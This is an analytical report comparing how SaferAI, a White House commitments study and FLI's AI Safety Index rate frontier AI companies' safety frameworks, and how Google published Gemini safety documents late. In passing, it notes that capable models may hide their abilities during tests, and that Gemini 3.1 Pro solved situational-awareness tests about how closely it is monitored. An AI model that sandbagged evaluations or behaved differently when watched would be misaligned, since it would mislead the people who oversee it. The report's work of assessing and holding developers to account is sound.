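Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing clause on every criterion. They take this as a sign that much better frameworks are feasible now. That seems right for the text of the frameworks, but it is less clear that companies could carry out what the text promises. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best clause comes from outside the five leading developers, and Stelling and colleagues concede that companies with weaker models may find ambitious promises easy to publish because nobody presses them to deliver.

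### The earlier rounds and DeepMind's reply

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024. Of the six companies rated, Anthropic scored highest, with 2.2 out of 5, and xAI scored lowest, with 0 (Chow, 2024, *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*). SaferAI rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak", and Meta and Mistral AI "very weak".

By its second round, in July 2025, SaferAI had switched to 65 criteria and percentage scores. TIME reported scores of 35% for Anthropic, 33% for OpenAI, 22% for Meta, 20% for DeepMind and 18% for xAI. Meta had risen from the equivalent of 14% and xAI from zero. Meta unexpectedly overtook DeepMind, whose score had been twice Meta's in the first round, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

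Meta had published its framework in February 2025, so part of its rise was real. But SaferAI had also narrowed its assessment from everything a company published, including research papers and system cards, in 2024 to frameworks alone in 2025. It did so on the grounds that frameworks are formal commitments and that the old approach favoured companies that publish a lot. The change probably lowered DeepMind's score, because DeepMind does a great deal of safety research. So DeepMind's fall between the rounds doesn't show that its risk management got worse.

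A DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the ratings "don't take into account all of Google DeepMind's AI safety efforts". By then, SaferAI was leaving some of those efforts out by design. Its founder, Siméon Campos, agreed that Google did some good safety research and said it scored low because it made few solid commitments. DeepMind's reply did not address that complaint. Research can make a model safer, but the public can't learn from it what the company will do when a model crosses a threshold.

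The later paper shows where Meta gained its lead. Meta describes concrete scenarios in which a model could cause a catastrophe, and it got 41% for modelling risks, against DeepMind's 13%. Meta also got 63% for watching for new kinds of risk after release, against DeepMind's 10%. DeepMind did better on setting levels of security for its models, with 63% against 38%. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also counts research and other conduct, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. A broad assessment of that kind is a better guide than SaferAI's ranking to which company is safer overall.

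There is little evidence that the ratings made companies write better frameworks. xAI and DeepMind both revised theirs during the study, and both weakened some commitments. xAI had said it would notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies, and changed this to "we may notify". DeepMind replaced three named oversight councils with an "appropriate governance function". Anthropic had removed commitments on insider threats days before it released its Claude 4 models, which Campos called "very bad process". The clearest case of influence is G42, which SaferAI advised.

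### What happens when a company breaks its promise

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness of their method, which is that it grades promises at face value. xAI got a joint top score of 75% for committing to report its risks publicly. Yet in July 2025 it had released Grok 4 without a model card, despite having promised to share evaluation results. OpenAI's framework came second overall, but within two months of the paper's release The Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking it. The method can also underrate a company that does more internally than it has written down.

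The criteria also test whether a process exists but not how good it is. A company can earn credit for defining a threshold even if it sets the threshold so high that a dangerous model falls below it, and for outside audits even if the auditors lack expertise or independence. A rater would need internal documents and test data to detect either problem, and SaferAI did not have them.

SaferAI acknowledges that public ratings can tempt companies to promise more than they intend to do. SB 53 gives large developers a reason to promise less, because it penalises them for breaking their own frameworks. Their lawyers may reasonably prefer "may" to "will". SaferAI helps counter this by marking down discretionary wording, though its scoring cannot detect whether a company has broken its framework.

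But this works only if SaferAI grades the document that the law covers. For Anthropic, it graded the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it considered more comprehensive, instead of the Frontier Compliance Framework that Anthropic wrote for California's SB 53. Anthropic's 34% score is therefore weak evidence of how strong its promises under that law are.

### Whether standards from aviation and nuclear power fit

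It seems unfair to give AI developers 0% for failing to state the probability and severity of the harm they accept when nobody knows how to estimate those numbers well. Engineers can set limits for a reactor using decades of operating records on a hazard that changes slowly, whereas AI developers have no such records and their products change every few months.

Stelling and colleagues reply that the differences call for more caution. Aviation and nuclear power became safer partly by learning from accidents, and a pandemic started with an AI-designed pathogen might leave no chance to learn. Models may improve suddenly, and more capable ones may hide their abilities during tests. Companies also have unusually strong commercial reasons to release new models. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria an "aspirational benchmark" and expect low scores from a young field. *Open Problems in Frontier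 AI Risk Management* (2026) starts from a similar position, presenting traditional risk management as a useful way to identify, analyse and reduce AI's safety risks.

This reply is a good argument for planning ahead, but it doesn't make the missing numbers any easier to produce. The results suggest that the objection applies more to risk analysis and evaluation than to governance. A company that copied its peers' best governance clauses would score 75% in that category, against a median of 20%. Banking and other industries already use risk committees, internal auditors and risk officers, and a company needs no scientific breakthrough to appoint them, so a low governance score is fair criticism. Copying the best clauses on risk analysis and evaluation would get a company only to 39%. The authors accept that mature methods may not exist there yet, so a low score in that category partly reflects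 the state of the science.

A related dispute is about flexibility. Vague and changeable wording may be sensible if frameworks exist mainly to help companies learn, but it is a defect if they exist so that outsiders can hold companies to account. On the first view, Holden Karnofsky's complaint about the pressure that Anthropic's old rules created has some merit. SaferAI doesn't choose between these purposes, but its grades plainly favour accountability, and SB 53 has moved the law towards it. The expert panel that graded companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading developers had since published fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority.

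### A different design: the White House commitments

Grading companies against their own words also avoids the argument about borrowed standards. In 2023, fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, covering areas such as testing, security and watermarking. Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a verbatim excerpt. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the excerpt described.

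The average score in the White House study was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%, and Apple came last with 13%. Google's 77% is compatible with DeepMind's 20% from SaferAI because the White House study scored companies on whether there was adequate evidence that they had taken the steps they agreed to take, while SaferAI rated how close their policies came to an ideal.

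Two authors separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6% of them. The whole team then settled the rest. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people answering yes-or-no questions by coin toss would agree about half the time, so the scorers got roughly halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague commitments. For instance, it is hard to say how much "protecting children" is enough. Meta got that point for working with child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

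Grading companies on their own words can also give them points they did nothing to earn. The watermarking commitment applies to audio and images, and companies that made no such models got full marks for it. Those marks are worth four points out of 30, or 13%, the same as Apple's total score. The 53% average weights every indicator equally, and it falls to 49% if the eight commitments are weighted equally instead.

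The paper is also inconsistent about its most striking result. The abstract says companies averaged 17% on securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model, but the results section gives 22.9%. The difference comes from the data company Palantir, which the text lists among eleven companies with 0% but the table of scores gives full marks. The 53% average matches the table. It is unclear from the paper which Palantir score is correct, but security has the lowest average of any commitment either way. Readers can trace the discrepancy only because the paper includes every individual score.

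Unlike SaferAI, Wang and colleagues look for evidence that a company acted on its commitments. But they accept only evidence that the company disclosed, and exclude leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They argue that this is fairer because each company then controls its own score. It also means that a company can lose points for good work it didn't disclose, and that a breach it never disclosed does not lower its score. They recommend that future commitments require each signatory to publish, perhaps six months later, what it did about each promise. Anthropic already had a web page listing its commitments beside the actions it had taken. Wang and colleagues recommend this page as a model for the other companies, though they do not vouch for everything on it.

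## The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

SaferAI grades what companies have written in their safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asks a panel of experts to grade companies' safety practices more broadly, including how their models behave and how they treat employees who raise concerns. FLI has published four editions of its AI Safety Index since December 2024, with grades from A+ to F. The latest, *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), ranked Anthropic first of nine companies with a C+ and the French company Mistral last with an F. In a two-page summary, FLI says it wants to create "reputational pressure" on companies to meet higher standards.

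### How FLI makes the index

FLI chooses companies mainly by their models' rank on Arena, a public leaderboard, and includes at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Its staff then collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, access for outside testers |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents, military use |
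| Safety frameworks | 4 | The four dimensions that SaferAI uses |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, whistleblowing policies |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published instructions for models, incident reports, positions on AI laws |

FLI uses an indicator only if the available evidence shows meaningful differences between companies, which rules out some important practices. For example, no indicator covers spending on protecting model weights from theft, because companies rarely disclose it. This omission is significant because security was the weakest area in the study of the White House commitments.

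The staff put their evidence into grading sheets, with links to the sources. They prefer companies' own documents, such as system cards, but also use news investigations, outside benchmarks and companies' answers to a survey. For the July 2026 edition they stopped collecting evidence on 3 June and sent the sheets to the reviewers that day.

The seven reviewers were volunteers from universities and nonprofits. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI; Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing; and Sneha Revanur, founder of Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. Russell, Revanur, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj have served on all four panels.

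Reviewers give each company a letter grade in each domain, though some reviewers don't cover every domain. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asks them to apply an absolute standard rather than simply rank the companies. For risk assessment, the *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* reserved an A for companies with a detailed understanding of all their systems' risks and outside verification. A serious effort with notable limitations earned a C, and a company that had not seriously tried got an F.

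FLI sets no weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer can give most weight to outside testing and another to biological weapons. SaferAI's 65 criteria, by contrast, have fixed weights. FLI averages the reviewers' grades to get a domain score, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. Each domain therefore counts for a sixth of the overall score, however many indicators it has.

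### Results since 2024

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (earlier Zhipu AI) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
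| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |

In July 2026 Anthropic led in every domain except risk assessment, where OpenAI overtook it with a broader set of tests and more varied outside testing. Existential safety was the weakest domain. No company got more than a D+, and six got an F. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had not published safety frameworks. xAI failed on current harms after reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to mass-produce child sexual abuse material.

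Four of the six companies in the first edition now have higher scores, and OpenAI has gained almost a full grade point. But most of the improvement came in 2025. Between December 2025 and July 2026, only Meta's score rose.

### Working through Anthropic's grade

FLI's letter grades correspond to numbers on the US grade point scale. An A is 4.0, a B is 3.0 and so on down to 0 for an F, with 0.3 added for a plus and subtracted for a minus. Anthropic's six grades for July 2026 average 2.55 on this scale, but FLI published a score of 2.66.

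The gap comes from rounding. FLI calculates the overall score from the exact domain scores, not their letter grades. Each number on the scale is the minimum for its grade, so a B- requires at least 2.7, and a C+ covers scores from 2.3 up to just below 2.7. Anthropic's 2.66 is therefore a C+, though it is only 0.04 below the B- cutoff.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published only letter grades for the domains in its July 2026 index. FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2025) for July 2025 also gives the exact scores, which readers can use to check this explanation.

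| Domain | 2026 letter | Value | 2025 letter | Value | Exact 2025 score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | C+ | 2.3 | C+ | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Current harms | B- | 2.7 | B- | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Safety frameworks | B- | 2.7 | C | 2.0 | 2.15 |
| Existential safety | D+ | 1.3 | D | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Governance | B | 3.0 | A- | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Information sharing | B+ | 3.3 | A- | 3.7 | 3.7 |
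| Average | | 2.55 | | 2.57 | 2.64 |

The exact 2025 scores average 2.64, matching the overall score FLI published that month, while the letter grades average 2.57. In 2026, rounding lowered the scores by an average of 0.11 points per domain. It could have lowered them by up to 0.35, so 2.66 is well within the range consistent with the six letter grades.

Rounding scores down to letter grades can make a tiny change look important. OpenAI fell from C+ to C between December 2025 and July 2026, and FLI marked the drop with a downward arrow, but its score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28. If five reviewers graded a domain and one of them gave OpenAI a full letter less than before, its overall score would fall by about 0.03 (1 ÷ 5 ÷ 6), which equals the whole decline. The text of FLI's report also mistakenly lists 2.28 as a C+, while the scorecard lists it as a C.

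### When a new grade reflects new conduct

Anthropic rose from C to C+ between the first two editions, but that is weak evidence that it became safer. The increase came entirely from two domains whose indicators FLI had rewritten. Anthropic's transparency score rose from 1.63 to 3.7 and its governance score from 2.42 to 3.7, while its scores in the other four domains fell slightly overall. In 2024, for example, the transparency domain covered lobbying and leaders' public statements about catastrophic risk. In 2025, FLI moved lobbying to governance and began scoring transparency partly on whether companies published the instructions they give their models, which Anthropic did.

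In December 2025, FLI moved its lobbying indicator again, from governance to information sharing. In July, the reviewers had given Anthropic and xAI credit in the governance domain for supporting SB 1047, an earlier Californian AI safety bill, and had marked down OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for lobbying against safety laws. In December, the governance grades of Anthropic and xAI fell and those of the other three rose. All five grades moved in the direction one would expect from moving the indicator alone, though some of these companies had also changed their practices.

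DeepSeek's score rose from 0.37 to 1.02 in the second half of 2025 and fell to 0.47 by the following July. For the December edition, FLI gave reviewers a guide to Chinese AI regulation, after conceding that its method might be unfair to companies that follow state rules instead of publishing voluntary ones. The guide probably explains part of the rise, but it can't explain the fall, because FLI kept it for the next edition.

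Some grades do seem to follow conduct. Anthropic won praise in July 2025 for not training its models on users' conversations by default, and then started doing so. Its grade for current harms fell from B- to C+ in the next edition, though FLI had also replaced some of the benchmarks. But Anthropic's grade for risk assessment rose to a B in the same edition, even though the company had stopped running a trial with human participants to test how much its model helps people with biological weapons. The panel had singled out that trial for praise.

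OpenAI's grade for current harms fell much further, from B to C-. In FLI's press release for the December edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) attributes much of the decline in this domain to incidents involving ChatGPT. The reviewers urged OpenAI to do more to prevent psychosis and suicide among users. None of the domain's seven indicators covered such incidents at the time, and FLI added one only in 2026. This shows that the main advantage of an expert panel is its ability to respond to serious harms that nobody thought to include in the indicators, though it also makes grades from different editions harder to compare.

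### What the company survey adds

FLI's first survey had 85 questions, and only xAI and Zhipu AI answered them. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta referred FLI to documents they had already published, and OpenAI declined to take part. xAI's respondent answered a question about an internal audit team with "I, Dan, look around and go to various random meetings", and answered "Not E's style" when asked whether a body reviewed decisions to release models. Zhipu AI reported a safety team of 50 people, 48 of whom worked on the security of its models' content.

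FLI has since cut the survey to about 35 questions on subjects that companies rarely discuss in public. Almost half are about whistleblowing, and others cover outside testing and the use of new models inside the company. In the latest version, FLI also asks whether outside testers have financial ties to the company.

OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI answered the survey in July 2025, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined them that December. Cumming's press release announced that "five leading companies participated in the scorecard's survey for the first time". Five was a record total, but only two of the companies were new. In 2026, Meta answered for the first time and xAI stopped answering, so the total stayed at five.

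Companies may disclose facts in the survey that they would not otherwise advertise. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that outside testing of its model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The reviewers drew on this in criticising the industry for neglecting risks from models that companies use internally before release. OpenAI also said that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of serious incidents.

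Other answers are impossible to check from outside. Anthropic said it had fully implemented most of the safeguards in its safety framework, and FLI passed this to the reviewers as the company's own statement. Unlike a government delegation before a UN committee, companies can also ignore the questions, and four of the nine sent FLI nothing in 2026.

### Evidence of influence

The index gets a lot of press coverage. The Future of Life Institute's page for the first edition, *AI Safety Index* (2024), lists articles in TIME, CNBC and Tom's Guide, among others. The Tom's Guide headline began "Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard". The New York Times, the Financial Times and Reuters covered the December 2025 edition, according to the institute. Fortune (2025) focused on the Ds and Fs for existential safety, and quoted the institute's president, the MIT professor Max Tegmark, saying that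 reviewers found the lack of plans "kind of jarring". Letter grades clearly attract attention, but coverage alone doesn't show that any company changed what it does.

Participation in the survey is better evidence. Two of six companies answered in 2024, and five of nine did in 2026, including all of the top four. Tegmark told Axios in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies. He is well placed to know, but he has an interest in saying so, and Axios quotes no company that confirms it.

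Anthropic's whistleblowing policy is the most plausible case of a changed safety practice. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI publish their whistleblowing policies in full, as OpenAI had done. The December 2025 *AI Safety Index* reported that Anthropic had shared more details in the survey and promised to release a public version soon. Anthropic had released it by July 2026.

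The timing is consistent with the index having had an influence, but no company is known to have publicly credited it with a change in its safety practices. Anthropic had another reason to act, because SB 53's whistleblower protections took effect between the two editions. The other three companies had received the same advice and had not published full policies a year later, though Google DeepMind and Meta had shared some details with FLI. OpenAI had published its policy before FLI's recommendation, following news reports about its restrictive agreements with departing employees.

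FLI's larger requests have had less success. It has asked every company for a credible plan to control AI that exceeds human abilities, and its reviewers say none has one. It also asked Meta to answer the survey and sign the European Code of Practice, and Meta did only the first, which was less demanding. Four leading companies weakened their commitments to pause development while FLI was grading them. The index has probably made companies somewhat more willing to share information, but there is little sign so far that it has made them accept burdensome restrictions.

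### Objections and replies

FLI advocates on AI policy as well as grading AI companies. In October 2025 it issued a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Endorsement of that statement is one of the index's 37 indicators. In February 2026 FLI launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. Axios reported that several of the reviewers share FLI's concerns about advanced AI.

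FLI answers that it chose the reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and that they do all the grading. That is only a partial answer, because FLI also picks the indicators and collects the evidence. The published scores are a better defence, because they suggest that FLI's views don't decide who comes top, though they may well make the grades harsher. If existential safety, the domain closest to FLI's campaigns, were left out, Anthropic would rise to a B-, but the ranking would stay the same, except that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are 0.01 apart, might swap places. Endorsing the statement doesn't seem to help much either. Z.ai's chief executive signed it and Z.ai answered the survey, yet Z.ai got a D for information sharing, the same as Alibaba Cloud and xAI, which did neither.

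A second problem is that much of the evidence comes from the companies being graded. FLI concedes that it "cannot independently verify individual company claims" and has to assume that official reports are true. In 2024 Zhipu AI said it watermarked everything its models produced, but its website did not appear to document this. As a safeguard, FLI labels survey answers and publishes them in full so that employees and journalists can contradict them. This helps only when somebody knows the truth and is willing to talk. The gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters, for example, did not become public until two months after FLI stopped collecting evidence for the 2026 edition.

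Companies can also improve their grades by cooperating with the grader. In 2024, if a company did not engage with the survey, FLI lowered its transparency grade by one step, such as from C to C-. xAI and Zhipu AI ranked highest for transparency, even though xAI had published no substantial risk assessments. They would have ranked highest even without the penalty, partly because reviewers liked xAI's support for SB 1047. Answering the survey is now one of ten indicators for information sharing. If a reviewer weighted all ten equally, moving from an F to an A on the survey indicator would add 4.0 ÷ 10 ÷ 6, or about 0.07, to the overall score.

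That reward is small, and some credit for openness seems reasonable. Anthropic got an A- for information sharing in July 2025 without answering the survey. The indirect effect may be larger, because a company that describes an unpublished policy in the survey can gain credit for the policy itself. Google DeepMind did this with its whistleblowing policy in December 2025, when its governance grade rose from D to C-.

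Readers also can't see how far the reviewers disagreed, because FLI keeps their individual grades confidential. A C could mean that everyone chose a C, or that half the panel chose an A and the other half an F. The written comments and the scores offer a few clues. On governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found almost nothing to assess, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. Mistral got an F in five domains and a D- in the sixth, but its total is too high for all those Fs to have been zeros, so at least one reviewer must have given it a passing grade in one of those five domains. Confidentiality presumably lets reviewers be frank about companies they may work with, but FLI could preserve it and still publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain.

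Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalises companies for releasing their model weights, even though this lets customers build in the safety controls they need. Reviewers have criticised the release of weights because it lets anyone remove a model's safeguards. But Mistral had also promised at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework and had not done so. Releasing weights does not prevent a company from publishing a framework, as Meta did in 2025 while it was still releasing the weights of its leading models.

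Finally, the grades go out of date quickly. FLI stopped collecting evidence for the December 2025 edition on 8 November, and by publication Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI had all released newer models. In a worse example, the July 2025 edition gave xAI a D, the company's best grade so far, but the reviewers had finished grading too early to consider Grok 4, which xAI released that month.

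Without a cut-off date, FLI would be judging some companies on newer evidence than others. FLI names major events that it missed and publishes a new edition roughly every six months. But a reader should still check which model a grade refers to. In July 2026, for example, the reviewers' evidence on xAI's safety tests was for Grok 4.1, a model from the previous November.

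## Google's late safety documents for Gemini

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers depend heavily on what companies publish, and companies sometimes release a model first and publish its safety tests later. On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without a model card. The first card came out 22 days after the release, and detailed results came out after 34 days. Google named the model's outside testers only in August, when a group of UK lawmakers accused it of breaking its promises. In February 2026 Google again released a much stronger system first and published the safety results a week later.

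### Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025

PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in developing the most powerful AI, gives the fullest list of dates in its briefing *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. Reporting by TIME and by Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, supports the briefing's main dates.

| Date in 2025 | Days after release | Event |
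| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 March | 0 | Google releases the model, labelled "experimental" |
| 2 April | 8 | Google tells Fortune that a safety report is "forthcoming" |
| 3 April | 9 | Google's head of product for Gemini says there is no card because the release is experimental |
| 9 April | 15 | Fortune reports that Google has not answered questions about government testing |
| 16 April | 22 | Google publishes the first card, with a "preview" version of the model |
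| 28 April | 34 | Google issues a 17-page update with specific test results and a mention of unnamed outside testers |
| Late June | About 90 | Google publishes a longer technical report |
| 29 August | 157 | PauseAI's UK branch publishes the lawmakers' letter |

The accounts differ on small points. Fortune counted six pages in the first model card, while TIME counted eight. PauseAI says anyone could use the model for free from 25 March, but TIME reports that Google opened it to all its free users a few days before 3 April.

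The first model card contained little about safety. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). He suggested that Google either hadn't finished its tests or had decided to hold back the results until the full release. Google said it had tested the model before releasing it. In the April update, Google reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking.

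### What Google had promised

Google made its most relevant voluntary promises in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) and the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). It had also accepted a G7 code of conduct with a similar promise of public reporting.

| Promise | What Google did |
| --- | --- |
| White House: publish reports, including safety evaluations, for "all new significant model public releases" beyond the current frontier | Published a brief card after 22 days and specific results after 34 |
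| Seoul, paragraph I: assess risks before deployment, considering outside evaluations "as appropriate" | Said it had run tests before release, but gave the UK's AI Security Institute the model only afterwards |
| Seoul, paragraph VII: be publicly transparent about this work, except where that would add risk or reveal sensitive commercial information | Published no test results for the first three weeks |
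| Seoul, paragraph VIII: explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks | Named no outside testers until August |

Google's best defence is that none of these promises has a publication deadline. Paragraph I requires an assessment before deployment, but it doesn't require a company to publish the assessment by then. In its briefing, PauseAI accounts for this by accusing Google of violating only the "spirit" of paragraph I. It alleges an explicit violation only of paragraph VIII, because Google had not disclosed whether governments were involved, even when reporters asked. Paragraph VIII has no deadline either, but months of silence are hard to reconcile with a promise to explain.

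Google's other defence was that the model was "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that such releases were limited and meant to gather feedback, and that a model card would follow when the model went into production. But Google had just opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, saying it wanted to get it "into more people's hands asap". Doshi's policy would be reasonable for a trial with a few hundred testers, but not for a release of that size.

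The White House commitments apply to public releases and contain no exception for experiments. They cover only models more powerful than any already released, but Google was advertising that Gemini 2.5 Pro led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". The Seoul text doesn't define deployment, but a promise to assess a model before deploying it would mean little if the public could use the model before it counted as deployed. Google published the first Gemini 2.5 Pro model card with the preview version, which PauseAI describes as essentially the same model as the experimental one.

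### The lawmakers' letter

PauseAI volunteers emailed their members of parliament to ask them to sign PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive. The press reported 60 signatories, and the letter's web page now lists 63. Only 14 are members of the House of Commons. Another 22 are peers and bishops, and 27 sit in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

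The signatories called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timeline for future safety reports, and to disclose which governments and outside testers examined each model, and when.

The letter is less precise than the briefing behind it. It says a "minimal" card appeared a month after the release, but that card appeared after three weeks, and the April update had 17 pages. It also quotes the promise of public transparency without the exception for sensitive information. Neither slip affects the main complaint, and Google did not raise either one when it replied that it was fulfilling its commitments.

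Google answered one of the questions it had avoided since April when it told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK institute and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It said the institute had received the model only after 25 March, so the institute's tests could not have informed the decision to release it. This disclosure was more damaging than anything in the letter, whose signatories had complained only that Google would not say whether the institute was involved. Sharing the model that late doesn't clearly break paragraph I, because the words "as appropriate" leave the choice of outside evaluators largely to the company.

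The British government, which had co-hosted the summit, did not take a position on the dispute. In July a minister, Feryal Clark, had answered a parliamentary question about Google's compliance. Clark (2025) wrote in *Google: Artificial Intelligence* that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements, but gave no assessment of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The letter also does not show that Google was the worst offender. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the group chose Google because DeepMind is based in London. OpenAI also took 22 days to publish a safety report for Deep Research, which it released in February 2025. It then published none for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*.

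### Deep Think in February 2026

On 12 February 2026 Google released a major update to Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult reasoning problems. In its announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, Google reported a score of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test built from unfamiliar logic puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Subscribers to Google's Ultra plan could use the update immediately, and selected researchers and businesses could apply for access through Google's developer interface. The announcement contained no safety results, although the previous generation, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had its own model card (2025).

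The version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) then in force required a further risk assessment if a new version of a model had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new evaluations. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think was running on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When The Midas Project followed up, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and found the model safe to launch.

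A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card. Gallagher infers from the timing that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, so users appeared to have had an unannounced frontier model for seven days. Google largely confirmed this in *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, which describes the model as the "upgraded core intelligence" behind the previous week's results. The scores are also consistent with this. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, 7.5 points below the Deep Think update, so the new model could account for 46 of the 53.5 points by which the update beat Gemini 3 Pro.

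It is less clear whether Google broke its framework, which required it to assess the model but not to publish the assessment. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a full evaluation that focused on Deep Think mode, but the card is dated only February, so outsiders can't tell whether Google completed the evaluation before 12 February. Google published no results until a week after that date. The card also describes 3.1 Pro as based on Gemini 3 Pro, so the spokesperson's first answer may have been loosely worded rather than meant to mislead.

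California's SB 53 had been in force for six weeks by then. If the law covered the system behind Deep Think as a new or substantially modified model, the missing card may have been a legal problem as well as a broken norm.

Google's first answer also confused the public debate. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argued that critics were missing the point because anyone willing to use enough computing power could already get similar results from existing models. In his view, if companies tested each model with a large computing budget when they first released it, a new mode would add little risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, answered that a mode with clearly better methods than outsiders could build would need its own tests, and that making such results cheap and easy to obtain also helps attackers. Both assumed that Deep Think still ran on Gemini 3 Pro.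 Brown may well be right about computing power, but that doesn't excuse missing documents for a new model.

When the results came out, they were mostly reassuring. The model had passed Google's early-warning level for cyberattacks, as Gemini 3 Pro had, but remained below the level at which Google considers the risk severe. In cybersecurity tests, Deep Think mode did considerably worse than the ordinary mode once Google accounted for how much computing power it used. However, the model almost always solved three tests of situational awareness that no earlier model had solved consistently. These tests measure whether a model can work out facts about its circumstances, such as how closely people are monitoring it. Researchers who study loss of control would have wanted that information when the system became available.

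### Why timing matters to critics

An outsider can prove that a document was late by comparing two public dates. PauseAI linked to Internet Archive copies of Google's model card, saved from the same web address on 17 April and 2 May 2025, so readers could see what Google had added in between. These checks required no inside access or technical training, which is one reason a letter signed by bishops and backbenchers could make a credible case.

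The harm from a late document is harder to measure. Most people decide whether to use a model, and most journalists write about it, within days of its release. If the test results arrive a month later, a critic who finds a flaw in them is asking the company to withdraw a product that people already rely on. In the meantime, anyone who wants to misuse the model can experiment with it, while independent researchers don't know which dangers the company has tested for. Late publication also makes it difficult to verify that the company ran the tests before deciding to release the model, since it could run some of them afterwards and include them in the same report.

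Late publication is weak evidence that a model is dangerous. Google eventually reported that both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro were below its thresholds for severe risk. A company can also avoid criticism for lateness by publishing a document on time, even if it contains little detail.

### Whether Google's practice changed

Google documented its next flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, better. It released the model in November 2025 and published a model card and the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) the same month. In December, Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside testers of Gemini 3. But the Gemini 3.1 Pro card names no outside testers, a disclosure the lawmakers had asked for with every release.

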